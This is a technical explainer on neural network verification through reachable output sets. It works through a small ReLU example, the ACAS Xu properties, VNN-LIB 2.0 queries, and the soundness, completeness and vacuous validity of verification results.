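# Verifying neural networks by their reachable output sets: valid and invalid input-output properties

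## What is a neural network's reachable output set?

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves. Most of these statements claim that every input in a given region produces an output in a permitted region. In an early example, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is sufficiently close and on a collision course. Such a proof has to account for every output the network can give for inputs in the region. The set of these outputs is the network's reachable output set for that region, and the statement is true exactly when the whole set lies within the permitted region.

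Such statements cover less than full correctness because full correctness can't always be defined. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture, so nobody can prove that an image classifier does it correctly. But we can often write down a particular thing that a network should always or never do.

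### The network as a function

After training, a network's numerical settings stay fixed, and the network is then simply a function f. It takes a list of n real numbers and returns a list of m real numbers. One of Albarghouthi's first examples has a single input and a single output:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1)

This small function combines the two kinds of operation used by the networks in this report. The inner part, 2x + 1, is an affine map, which multiplies its inputs by constants, sums the results and adds another constant. The outer part is an activation function, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. At x = 1, the network returns 3. At x = −2, the affine part gives −3, so the network returns 0.

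A feedforward network alternates affine maps and ReLUs through a series of layers, with no loops. Each layer takes the list of numbers h from the layer before and computes ReLU(Wh + b), where W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. Each entry, with its own weighted sum and ReLU, is a neuron. The last layer often omits the ReLU. Without any ReLUs, a single layer could do the work of the whole network, because a sequence of affine maps is itself an affine map.

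ReLU is the dominant activation function in neural network verification. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks used in 25 sets of test problems, and 21 of those sets include networks with ReLUs.

ReLU networks suit exact reasoning because each neuron is either on or off. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, the entire network reduces to one affine map, which *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states as a theorem. The network's graph therefore consists of flat pieces. There may be a great many, since N neurons allow up to 2^N on-off patterns, but they meet along folds, so the output never jumps. All of this holds for exact real numbers. Deployed networks run in finite-precision arithmetic, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) warn in *VNN-LIB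 2.0* that verifiers often ignore the difference.

### Why testing leaves gaps

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs and look at the outputs. Each run checks only one point, and a continuous region has infinitely many. Even a coarse, finite version of the region usually has too many points to check. For example, an image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. If each pixel can take just two values, there are 2^784 images to check (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*), a number with 237 digits.

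Networks with few inputs also have this problem. Each of the collision avoidance networks has only five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judged insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous network. Spread evenly over five inputs, 1.5 million points would cover only about 17 values per input.

A neural network often behaves between its test points much as it does at them, but nothing in the architecture guarantees this. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that for any n points in d dimensions and any n output values, some two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights produces exactly those values at those points. So for any test set, some ReLU network gives the right answer at every test point and a badly wrong answer at one additional point. Passing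 every test therefore doesn't prove that a network is correct on untested inputs. The theorem concerns what networks can represent, not what training tends to produce, so it is no evidence that any particular well-tested network is faulty.

Testing a finite number of points can prove a property for every input if there is a limit on how far the output moves between those points. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) divides the input region into small cells, runs the network at the centre of each, and computes a bound on how much the output can change within the cell. The cells together cover every input in the region, so the result is a proof. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten divisions per input make 100,000 cells for a network with five inputs, and 10^784 for an MNIST image.

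Sampling without such a bound is still useful, mainly for finding faults. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the input region and then searches around the most extreme outputs it has found. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. These results are "high-confidence but unsound", meaning they can be wrong, according to the tool's own description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce.

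### Regions and images

Some notation makes the central claim exact. The input region X is the set of inputs that a requirement covers. Running the network on every one of them gives the set

f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }

Mathematicians know this as the image of X under f. In the verification literature it is the reachable output set, the name that Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, use, or sometimes just the reach set, as in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026). The output region Y is the set of outputs that the requirement allows, and everything outside Y is the unsafe set. An input-output property is then the claim

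f(X) ⊆ Y

in words, that the image lies inside the output region. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the same claim point by point: if x belongs to X, then f(x) belongs to Y. Others describe the two regions by logical conditions instead of sets, among them *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), and nothing of substance changes. The property is valid if the containment is true and invalid if it is false. An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses both words in these senses.

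A program cannot store every point in an infinite set, so it needs a short description of the set. Most of these descriptions use one of two kinds of shape.

In a box, each coordinate ranges over its own interval, independently of the others. The set of all pairs (x1, x2) with both numbers between −1 and 1 is a box, in this case a square. An n-dimensional box takes only 2n numbers to describe.

A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. Each inequality defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the polytope is the intersection of these half-spaces. Every box is a polytope, but polytopes can also have slanted sides, so they can express relations between coordinates such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1. A bounded polytope can also be described by its corners, but one description may be much longer than the other. For example, a box around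 an MNIST image needs 1,568 inequalities but has 2^784 corners.

Polytopes are convex, which means that the straight line between any two of their points stays inside. An affine map preserves convexity and turns a bounded polytope into another one, whose shape can be found by mapping the corners. A ReLU layer may not preserve convexity. For example, suppose one input x between −1 and 1 feeds two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). At most one of them is positive for any x, so the image is an L made of the lines from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The point (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between the tips of the L, but no input produces it. Xiang and colleagues proved that, in general, a ReLU layer turns a polytope into a union of polytopes, one for each on-off pattern that can occur.

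### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output. It is the running example for every method in the report.

- Inputs: x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1]
- Weighted sums: z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- Neurons: h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- Output: y = h1 + h2

All biases are 0. The design comes from the opening steps of a larger example by Singh, Gehr and colleagues. They chose whole-number weights for readability; weights in real networks look more like 0.031.

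The input region is a square with corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first step is affine, so we only need to follow the corners, which land on (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), in the same order. The possible pairs (z1, z2) therefore fill a diamond. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, by Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, draws this diamond for the same first layer. The algebra gives the same shape because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so both the sum and the difference of z1 and z2 must lie between −2 and 2, and any pair that meets those conditions comes from exactly one input in the square.

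The network then applies the ReLUs. Each of their inputs, z1 and z2, can be positive or negative, so there are four cases, one for each of the four triangles formed by the input square's two diagonals.

| Signs | Part of the input square | Resulting pairs (h1, h2) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | right | the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2·x1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | top | the edge from (0, 0) to (2, 0) | x1 + x2 |
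| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | bottom | the edge from (0, 0) to (0, 2) | x1 − x2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | left | the single point (0, 0) | 0 |

In the first case, the ReLUs leave the upper right quarter of the diamond, a triangle, unchanged. In the second and third cases, one coordinate becomes 0, which flattens a quarter of the diamond onto an edge of that triangle. In the last case, the remaining quarter collapses to the origin. The image of the square in terms of (h1, h2) is the union of these four pieces, which is exactly the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This image is convex, but the L-shaped example shows that an image need not be. Both h1 and h2 can reach 2, but never on the same input, because (2, 2) is well outside the triangle.

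The output y = h1 + h2 is smallest at the corner (0, 0), where it is 0, and largest along the slanted side, where it is 2. It also takes every value in between, because for any t from 0 to 2, the input (t/2, 0) gives h1 = h2 = t/2 and hence y = t. The reachable output set of the whole network is therefore exactly the interval [0, 2]. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, rely on the same absence of gaps in much larger networks. The output changes continuously as the input moves around a box, so a single output takes every value between its minimum and its maximum.

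### Three test properties

All three properties use the full square as their input region and differ only in the upper limit they place on y.

The properties y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5 are valid because the largest reachable output is 2, though the second has half the margin. The property y ≤ 1.5 is invalid. The input (1, 0) is a counterexample because it gives z1 = z2 = 1, so h1 = h2 = 1 and y = 2.

Random testing would probably find a violation of the third property quickly, since about 14% of the square gives an output above 1.5. But roughly one time in five, a set of ten random inputs would contain no violation. If the limit were 1.99, the property would still be invalid, but only about one input in 400 would violate it. No number of random inputs would prove the two valid properties.

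The answers are clear for this network because we know its exact image. A network with thousands of neurons instead of two has too many cases to list by hand, and a method may have to use a set somewhat larger than the true image. Such a method might prove y ≤ 3 but fail to prove y ≤ 2.5. Later sections judge each method by how it handles these three properties.

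## Which requirements can be written as containment?

The three test properties of the running example are all containment claims, and many practical requirements have the same form. We can often put other requirements in this form by adding outputs to the network or by running two copies of it side by side.

### Equivalent forms

Different verification methods start from different forms of the claim. In this list, U is the unsafe set, everything outside Y.

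- For every x in X, f(x) is in Y.
- f(X) ⊆ Y. This is the same claim in terms of the image.
- X ⊆ f⁻¹(Y). Here f⁻¹(Y) is the preimage of Y, the set of all inputs that the network maps into Y. It contains all of X exactly when every f(x) is in Y.
- f(X) ∩ U = ∅. In words, no reachable output is unsafe.
- The minimum of g(f(x)) over X is at least 0. Here g is a margin function, which is 0 or more for outputs in Y and negative for outputs in U.

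In the running example, a suitable margin for the limit y ≤ c is c − y. The largest output is 2, so the minimum margin is 1 for y ≤ 3, 0.5 for y ≤ 2.5 and −0.5 for y ≤ 1.5. A property fails at the inputs outside its preimage. The preimage contains the whole square for y ≤ 2.5, but for y ≤ 1.5 it leaves out the strip where x1 > 0.75 and a small triangle beside each end of the strip.

The property y ≤ 2 is valid with a minimum margin of 0, but y < 2 is invalid because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. A property that includes its boundary therefore needs a non-negative minimum margin, and one that excludes it needs a positive minimum margin. This assumes that X includes its edges. If we removed the right edge of the square, y could get as close to 2 as we like without reaching it, and y < 2 would be valid.

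Small changes to X can also make a valid property invalid. If the square extended to x1 = 1.0001, y ≤ 2 would be invalid. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints within a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted a slightly looser version of it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original constraints exactly.

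If Y requires two conditions together, we can check them one at a time. If Y allows either of two conditions, separate checks may both fail even though the property is valid, because some inputs may meet only one condition and the rest only the other. For example, an object-detection benchmark in the competition requires that at least one of the network's bounding boxes still identify the object after small changes to an image. We can check two input regions separately, because a property is valid on their union exactly when it is valid on each.

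### Local robustness

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Suppose it assigns class l to an image x̂. Local robustness says that no small change to the image alters the class, which is containment with

X = { x : |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

Y = { y : y_l ≥ y_j for every other class j }

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives this output region. In one competition benchmark, each image has 3,072 input values and ten possible classes, and ε is 1/255, one brightness step on a scale from 0 to 255. X is then a box defined by 6,144 inequalities, and Y is a polytope defined by nine, one for each rival class.

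The definition above permits ties, but Sälzer, Alsmann and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying And Interpreting Neural Networks using Finite Automata*, require the score for l to be strictly higher. They also limit the sum of the changes instead of each change separately, so with two inputs their X is a diamond.

In any version, we have to fix the class before x varies. Huang and colleagues' printed definition reverses this order, requiring only that for every x, some class scores at least as high as all the others. Every classifier satisfies this, because some score is always the highest. Their explanation in words and their containment form have the correct order.

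Another definition, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), requires f(x) to stay within a distance δ of f(x̂). This is also containment, because x̂ is fixed and f(x̂) is therefore a constant. The same reasoning covers any comparison with one fixed input. For example, Sälzer and colleagues use two copies of a network to check whether some features of x̂ determine the network's output, whatever values the other features take. One copy always receives x̂ and therefore always outputs f(x̂), so a single network with Y = {f(x̂)} is enough.

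### The ACAS Xu properties

ACAS Xu is the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from the opening example. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 GB with neural networks. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading relative to the drone's own, and the two speeds. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

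Property 3 covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its input region is a box:

- Distance: 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- Angle to the intruder: −0.06 to 0.06 radians, about 3.4° to either side
- Relative heading: 3.10 to 3.141592 radians, almost exactly opposite
- Own speed: 980 to 1,200 feet per second
- Intruder's speed: 960 to 1,200 feet per second

At these speeds, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. The property requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score. It holds if any of the other four scores is lower, so Y is a union of four half-spaces. The unsafe set U is a single polytope, in which the score for clear of conflict is no higher than any other, so f(X) ∩ U = ∅ is the most convenient form here. For local robustness, Y is the polytope and the unsafe set is the union.

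The ten standard properties are as follows.

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict does not have the highest score |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Advisory is not clear of conflict |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone | Advisory is not clear of conflict |
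| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advisory is strong right |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Advisory is clear of conflict |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Advisory is never a strong turn |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Advisory is clear of conflict or weak left |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Advisory is strong left |
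| 10 | Intruder far away | Advisory is clear of conflict |

The regions vary widely in size. Property 7 covers distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles and headings, and nearly all speeds. The box for property 3 has about one forty-millionth of that volume. Property 6 leaves out intruders roughly straight ahead, which splits its region into two boxes that we can check separately.

The competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and each of the others to one network, which gives 186 problems. Properties 3 and 4 originally excluded three networks, which handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would remain vertically separated for at least a minute. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory in those cases, so a counterexample on one of those networks is not necessarily a fault.

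### Limits that depend on the input

A bound on prediction error compares the output with a true value, which usually changes with the input. Fixed output limits can still work if we cut the input range into small pieces. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for learned indexes, networks that predict where a record is stored in a database. The benchmark pairs each input interval with an output interval that must contain the prediction.

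For example, suppose the true position stays between 200 and 204 on one piece of the input range, and we allow an error of 10. Any prediction between 194 and 210 is close enough, whatever the exact position. Requiring predictions to stay in that interval is slightly stricter than the original requirement, since it rules out a prediction of 192 even where the true position is 200. Using smaller pieces brings the two requirements closer together but creates more properties to check.

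We can also express a limit that depends on the input exactly, by having the network return the relevant inputs along with its output. Consider the requirement y ≤ x1 + 1 in the running example. No fixed set of outputs captures it, because an output of 2 is acceptable at x1 = 1 but not at x1 = 0. We therefore extend the network to return the pair (x1, y) and define the output region as all pairs (t, y) with y − t ≤ 1. On the right, top, bottom and left triangles of the square, y − x1 equals x1, x2, −x2 and −x1 respectively. None of these exceeds 1, so the property is valid. The image of the extended network is a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 2), and its longest side lies on the line y − t = 1.

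One extra neuron can carry x1 through the network, because ReLU(x1 + 1) − 1 equals x1 whenever x1 ≥ −1, and that neuron is always on. But the extra output helps only if the verifier tracks how it relates to y. If the verifier has only the separate bounds −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 2, the best upper bound it can derive for y − x1 is 3.

A benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller uses this approach. The controller's output must stay close to a linear function of the inputs, so the benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output and a layer that computes the linear limits. A power-grid benchmark puts the whole check inside the network. One part predicts how to run the grid, and another calculates how badly the prediction violates physical constraints. The property is then an upper limit on the violation. This makes the network more complicated, since the added part uses squares,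 sines and cosines as well as sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions.

### Staying inside a set

We often want a controller to keep a system within a set S of safe states. Let F map the system's current state to its next one, combining the controller with the physics of the system. If F(S) ⊆ S, a system that starts in S is still there after one step, and so after every later step. This property, called forward invariance, is containment with X = Y = S.

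As a toy example, suppose the state is (x1, x2) and the next state is (y − 1, x2), where y is the output of the running example. Because y is always between 0 and 2, y − 1 is between −1 and 1, so the square maps into itself. If the next state were (y − 0.9, x2), the state (1, 0) would move to (1.1, 0), outside the square.

Finding a suitable S is often the hard part. Some methods train another network, V, and define S as the set of states where V(x) ≤ 0. This S has no simple description, but a combined network can output both V(x) and V(F(x)), and its unsafe outputs are those with V(x) ≤ 0 and V(F(x)) > 0. The competition includes a benchmark of such safety certificates for nine control tasks, with the dynamics, constraints and control policy already built into each network.

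### Comparing two runs

Some requirements concern how the outputs for different inputs relate to each other. Monotonicity, for instance, requires that a larger input never gives a smaller output. The image alone does not determine whether a function meets this requirement. On the inputs from 0 to 1, the functions f(x) = x and f(x) = 1 − x have the same image, so any Y that contains one image also contains the other, but only the first function meets the requirement.

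The solution is a product construction. We combine two copies of the network into a larger function that takes a pair of inputs and returns both outputs:

F(x, x′) = (f(x), f(x′))

The input region is now a set of pairs, and so is the output region. This turns several relational properties into containment.

| Requirement | Pairs of inputs | Condition on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in one input | That input is at least as large in x′, and the others are equal | f(x) ≤ f(x′) |
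| Global robustness | Each input differs by at most δ | f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most ε |
| Agreement of networks f and g | x = x′ | f(x) and g(x′) differ by at most ε |

In the running example, y never falls as x1 rises, so the network is monotone in x1. The pair of inputs (0, −1) and (0, 0) is a counterexample to monotonicity in x2, because the output falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises. The network also satisfies a form of global robustness, because if each input changes by at most δ, the output changes by at most 2δ. Huang and colleagues describe the closely related Lipschitz property, which limits the ratio of the change in output to the change in input.

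The main difficulty is the size of the combined network. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs and ten inputs, which raises the upper limit on the number of on-off patterns from 2^300 to 2^600. Global properties also cover a much larger region than the small neighbourhood of one image. Agreement between two networks is somewhat easier to verify, since both receive the same input and we can require f(x) − g(x) to lie between −ε and ε.

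A classifier that uses at least two classes on a connected region cannot satisfy the obvious version of global robustness, which requires every two nearby inputs to receive the same class. This is because some inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary are arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues point to confidence-based robustness as an alternative, which permits a change of class only near such a boundary but requires a more complicated specification.

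### Claims that an input exists

"Some input in X gives an output in Y" is the negation of the containment claim that f(X) lies entirely outside Y. The same verifier can therefore decide it, and a counterexample to the containment claim proves that the desired input exists.

Requirements that mix "every" and "some" are harder to write as containment. For example, we might require that every output in Y comes from some input in X, or that every state of a system has some safe action. Copying the network a fixed number of times does not turn these requirements into containment.

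### How VNN-LIB expresses a property

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a standard format for neural networks, and the property from a separate file in a format called VNN-LIB. The VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the property y ≤ 2.5 on the running example, the main part of the file in version 2.0 could be:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
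  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line negates the property. If no input meets all the conditions, the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", so the property is valid. If the limit were 1.5, the input (1, 0) would meet all the conditions, and the verifier would return "satisfiable", so the property would be invalid.

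In version 1.0, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, people have to do this negation by hand. If someone wants to prove y ≥ 3 but forgets to negate it, the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable", because no input in the square gives an output that large. The user would then conclude that the property is valid, when every input violates it. Negation also turns "and" into "or", so robustness with ten classes becomes a list of nine ways to fail. The robustness requirement in Cordeiro and colleagues' example is one line of mathematics, but its VNN-LIB file, for a network with 792 inputs, is about two thousand lines long.

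Research papers use other conventions. Sälzer and colleagues say a network satisfies an "output reachability property" if some permitted input gives an output of the specified kind. Satisfying the property is therefore bad if the specified outputs are unwanted, whereas satisfying a robustness property in the same paper is good. One of the paper's theorems appears to reverse the condition for reachability. It uses an automaton, a simple abstract machine, that accepts exactly the specified input-output pairs. The automaton should accept nothing when the network does not satisfy the reachability property, but in the printed theorem it accepts nothing when the network does satisfy it.

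Huang and colleagues use "verification of output reachability" for another claim, f(X) = Y. In the running example, containment is valid for Y = [0, 2.5], but equality is false because the interval includes values outside the image.

### What version 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB 1.0 never had a formal grammar, and tools came to accept incompatible variants of it. It also assumed one network with one input array and one output array, so people had to merge two networks into a single ONNX file to compare them. Roy and colleagues, who set out the foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026, object that merging hides from the verifier which parts are copies of each other. People also end up verifying a different file from the one they deploy.

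Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and defines precisely what a query means. A query is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true. Roy and colleagues formalised the standard in Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Queries can also specify number types, such as 32-bit floating point. The type "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding in the deployed network.

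A query can now include several networks. To test whether the running example is monotone in x2, we declare it twice:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

With the bounds of the square added, the pair (0, −1) and (0, 0) satisfies this query, so the network is not monotone in x2. The "equal-to" line specifies that both declarations refer to the same network. A similar keyword, "isomorphic-to", is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect the verifier to do much less work because it can reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other, but they do not measure the reduction.

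Version 2.0 spread quickly. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version, and four of the six in the extended track existed only in that format. These included one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, both based on ACAS Xu. Some tools still fell back on version 1.0 when they encountered unrecognised features. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

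## What makes a property valid or invalid?

A property is valid if f(X) ⊆ Y and invalid if at least one input in X, called a counterexample, gives an output outside Y. Every property is one or the other, because a counterexample either exists or does not, whether or not anyone has found it. Roy and colleagues likewise define every VNN-LIB 2.0 query as either satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

A verifier can also return "unknown", but the property itself is still either valid or invalid. In the 2026 competition, three tools each decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems, finding 139 valid and 47 invalid. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, also found 47 counterexamples but couldn't decide two of the properties that the other three tools found valid.

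The opposite of an invalid property can also be invalid. In the running example, y ≤ 1.5 fails at (1, 0), where y = 2, and y > 1.5 fails at (0, 0), where y = 0, so both are invalid. A property is invalid if it is not always true, whether the network breaks it on one input or on all of them.

### Refuting a property is easier than proving it

A single input that violates a property makes it invalid. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) describes a toy network that takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never output a negative number. Its output at (1, 0) is negative, so the property is invalid. Anyone can check this by running the network once, without trusting the tool that found the input.

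The competition's scoring relies on this. The correct answers are generally unknown, so when tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues require the tool that answers "invalid" to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it themselves. A "valid" verdict needs no such evidence and normally counts as correct unless another tool produces a counterexample. A tool gains 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers eventually want to require proofs of "valid" verdicts too.

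Passing tests alone can't prove a property on a continuous region, and even an intensive search can miss a counterexample. Adversarial attacks are searches that typically follow a network's gradients towards a wrong answer. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting these attacks. They then discarded any case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

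The 2026 competition included a benchmark of 60 problems inspired by this work, some designed to contain hidden counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack before attempting a proof, found no counterexamples. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, earned points for counterexamples on 45 of the problems, though its team had proposed the benchmark.

### What each kind of set proves

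Verifiers often work with an over-approximation A of the true image, where f(X) ⊆ A, or an under-approximation B, where B ⊆ f(X).

- **If A ⊆ Y, the property is valid.** Every reachable output is in A, and everything in A is in Y. Xiang and colleagues prove this as a lemma, in the equivalent form that A contains no unsafe output.
- **If A is only partly inside Y, nothing follows.** The part outside Y may or may not contain a reachable output.
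- **If B is not contained in Y, the property is invalid.** Some point of B is outside Y. That point is reachable, so some input in X produces it, and that input is a counterexample.
- **If B ⊆ Y, nothing follows.** There may be reachable outputs that B leaves out.

If X is not empty, an over-approximation that lies entirely outside Y also proves that the property is invalid, because every input in X is then a counterexample. The exact image is always enough to determine whether the property is valid, since a property is valid exactly when Y contains that image.

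Suppose a method has shown that the output of the running example lies in [0, 3]. This proves y ≤ 3. It doesn't settle y ≤ 2.5, which is valid, or y ≤ 1.5, which is invalid, because the interval extends past both limits. Running the network at (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) gives outputs of 0, 1 and 1, which satisfy all three properties, including y ≤ 1.5. The input (1, 0) gives 2, which refutes y ≤ 1.5. A verifier with only the interval and these four outputs has to answer "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5.

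The same reasoning works with margins, since an over-approximation gives a lower bound on the minimum margin and any sampled input gives an upper bound. The verifier can return "valid" once the lower bound reaches 0, or "invalid" once the upper bound falls below 0. For y ≤ 2.5, the bounds are −0.5 and 0.5, so it can return neither yet.

SobolBox, the sampling tool from the first section, sometimes returns "valid" because its under-approximation lies inside Y. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received two penalties for incorrect results. Because nobody produced a counterexample, it also earned points for nine "valid" verdicts, one more than any other tool. We cannot tell from the scores whether all nine properties are valid.

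### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports an invalid property as valid. Liu and colleagues call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every property it reports as invalid really is invalid. They treat termination, the guarantee that the verifier eventually finishes, as a separate requirement. A verifier with all three qualities always returns the right answer, but it may take too long to be practical and can still run out of time in a competition.

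Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and so is one that always answers "invalid". The second program never answers "unknown", so completeness must also require that "invalid" verdicts be correct.

Some methods in Liu and colleagues' survey return "violated" whenever an over-approximation of the reachable set extends outside Y, even though the property may be valid. These methods are sound but incomplete. Without a counterexample, such a result is best read as "unknown".

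Zhou and colleagues call problems with a planted counterexample "unverifiable", meaning that the property is invalid, so no sound verifier could prove it. Readers could easily take the word to mean that the property is valid but too hard for current tools to prove.

### Properties that are valid for the wrong reason

If X is empty, every property is valid, because no input can be a counterexample. This can happen by accident, such as when someone swaps the bounds on x1 in the running example and writes x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ −1. No input meets both conditions, so a verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable" for any limit on y, and would "prove" both y ≤ 1.5 and y ≥ 100.

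Logicians call such properties vacuously valid. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a property as vacuous if part of it is irrelevant to whether the system satisfies it. It quotes an earlier report that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem. The rate for neural networks could be quite different.

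We can test whether the input region X is empty by removing the output condition from the query. If the verifier then finds a satisfying input, X is not empty.

Checking that the input region is non-empty is not enough when the property has a condition of its own. In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a network V to define a set of safe states, those with V(x) ≤ 0. They then verify that every state in the set meets the safety constraint and leads to another state in the set. When verification fails, they train V further on the counterexamples, which tends to shrink the set. In some of their experiments, the set disappeared. V(x) was then positive everywhere, so both properties were valid but useless. The input region was the whole state space and therefore non-empty, so the test needed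 here is whether any state has V(x) ≤ 0.

An output region can also be too permissive. If Y contains every possible output, the property is valid for every network. Less obviously, y ≥ 0 in the running example is valid whatever weights the first layer has, because the output is a sum of two ReLUs and can't be negative. Proving this property doesn't show anything about what the network has learned.

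### Strict and non-strict inequalities

The running example satisfies y ≤ 2 but not y < 2, so a verifier has to treat the boundary correctly. To test y ≤ 2, it should search for an input with y > 2. If it searches for y ≥ 2 instead, it will find (1, 0), where y = 2, and raise a false alarm. To test y < 2, it should search for y ≥ 2. If it searches for y > 2, it will find nothing and wrongly report that the property is valid. An unsafe set that is slightly too large can therefore make the verifier incomplete, and one that is slightly too small can make it unsound.

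Yang and colleagues accept some false alarms because their solver needs non-strict inequalities. A state violates the safety constraint if V(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) > 0, where h measures how far the state breaks the constraint. They search for states with h(x) ≥ 0 instead. They write that this causes false alarms only where V(x) and h(x) are both 0, but it also causes them where h(x) = 0 and V(x) is negative.

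The choice also matters for robustness. Zhou and colleagues count a tie between the correct class and another class as a violation, so an image whose two highest scores are equal could be a counterexample under their definition but not under the one in the previous section.

Rounding makes such cases harder to judge in practice. Under the 2026 competition rules, a counterexample whose output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it can't be used to penalise a tool that answered "valid". Two tools can therefore both earn points for opposite verdicts on the same problem.

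### Can a violation occur at a single point?

For most properties of ReLU networks, the answer is no. Suppose that:

- the network is continuous, so its output never jumps
- X is a box with some width in every direction
- Y includes its boundary, as it does when all its conditions use ≤ or ≥

If x* is a counterexample, f(x*) is some positive distance d from Y. Because f is continuous, all inputs sufficiently close to x* give outputs less than d from f(x*), so those outputs are also outside Y. The nearby inputs that belong to X are therefore counterexamples too, and they fill a positive volume even if x* is at a corner of the box.

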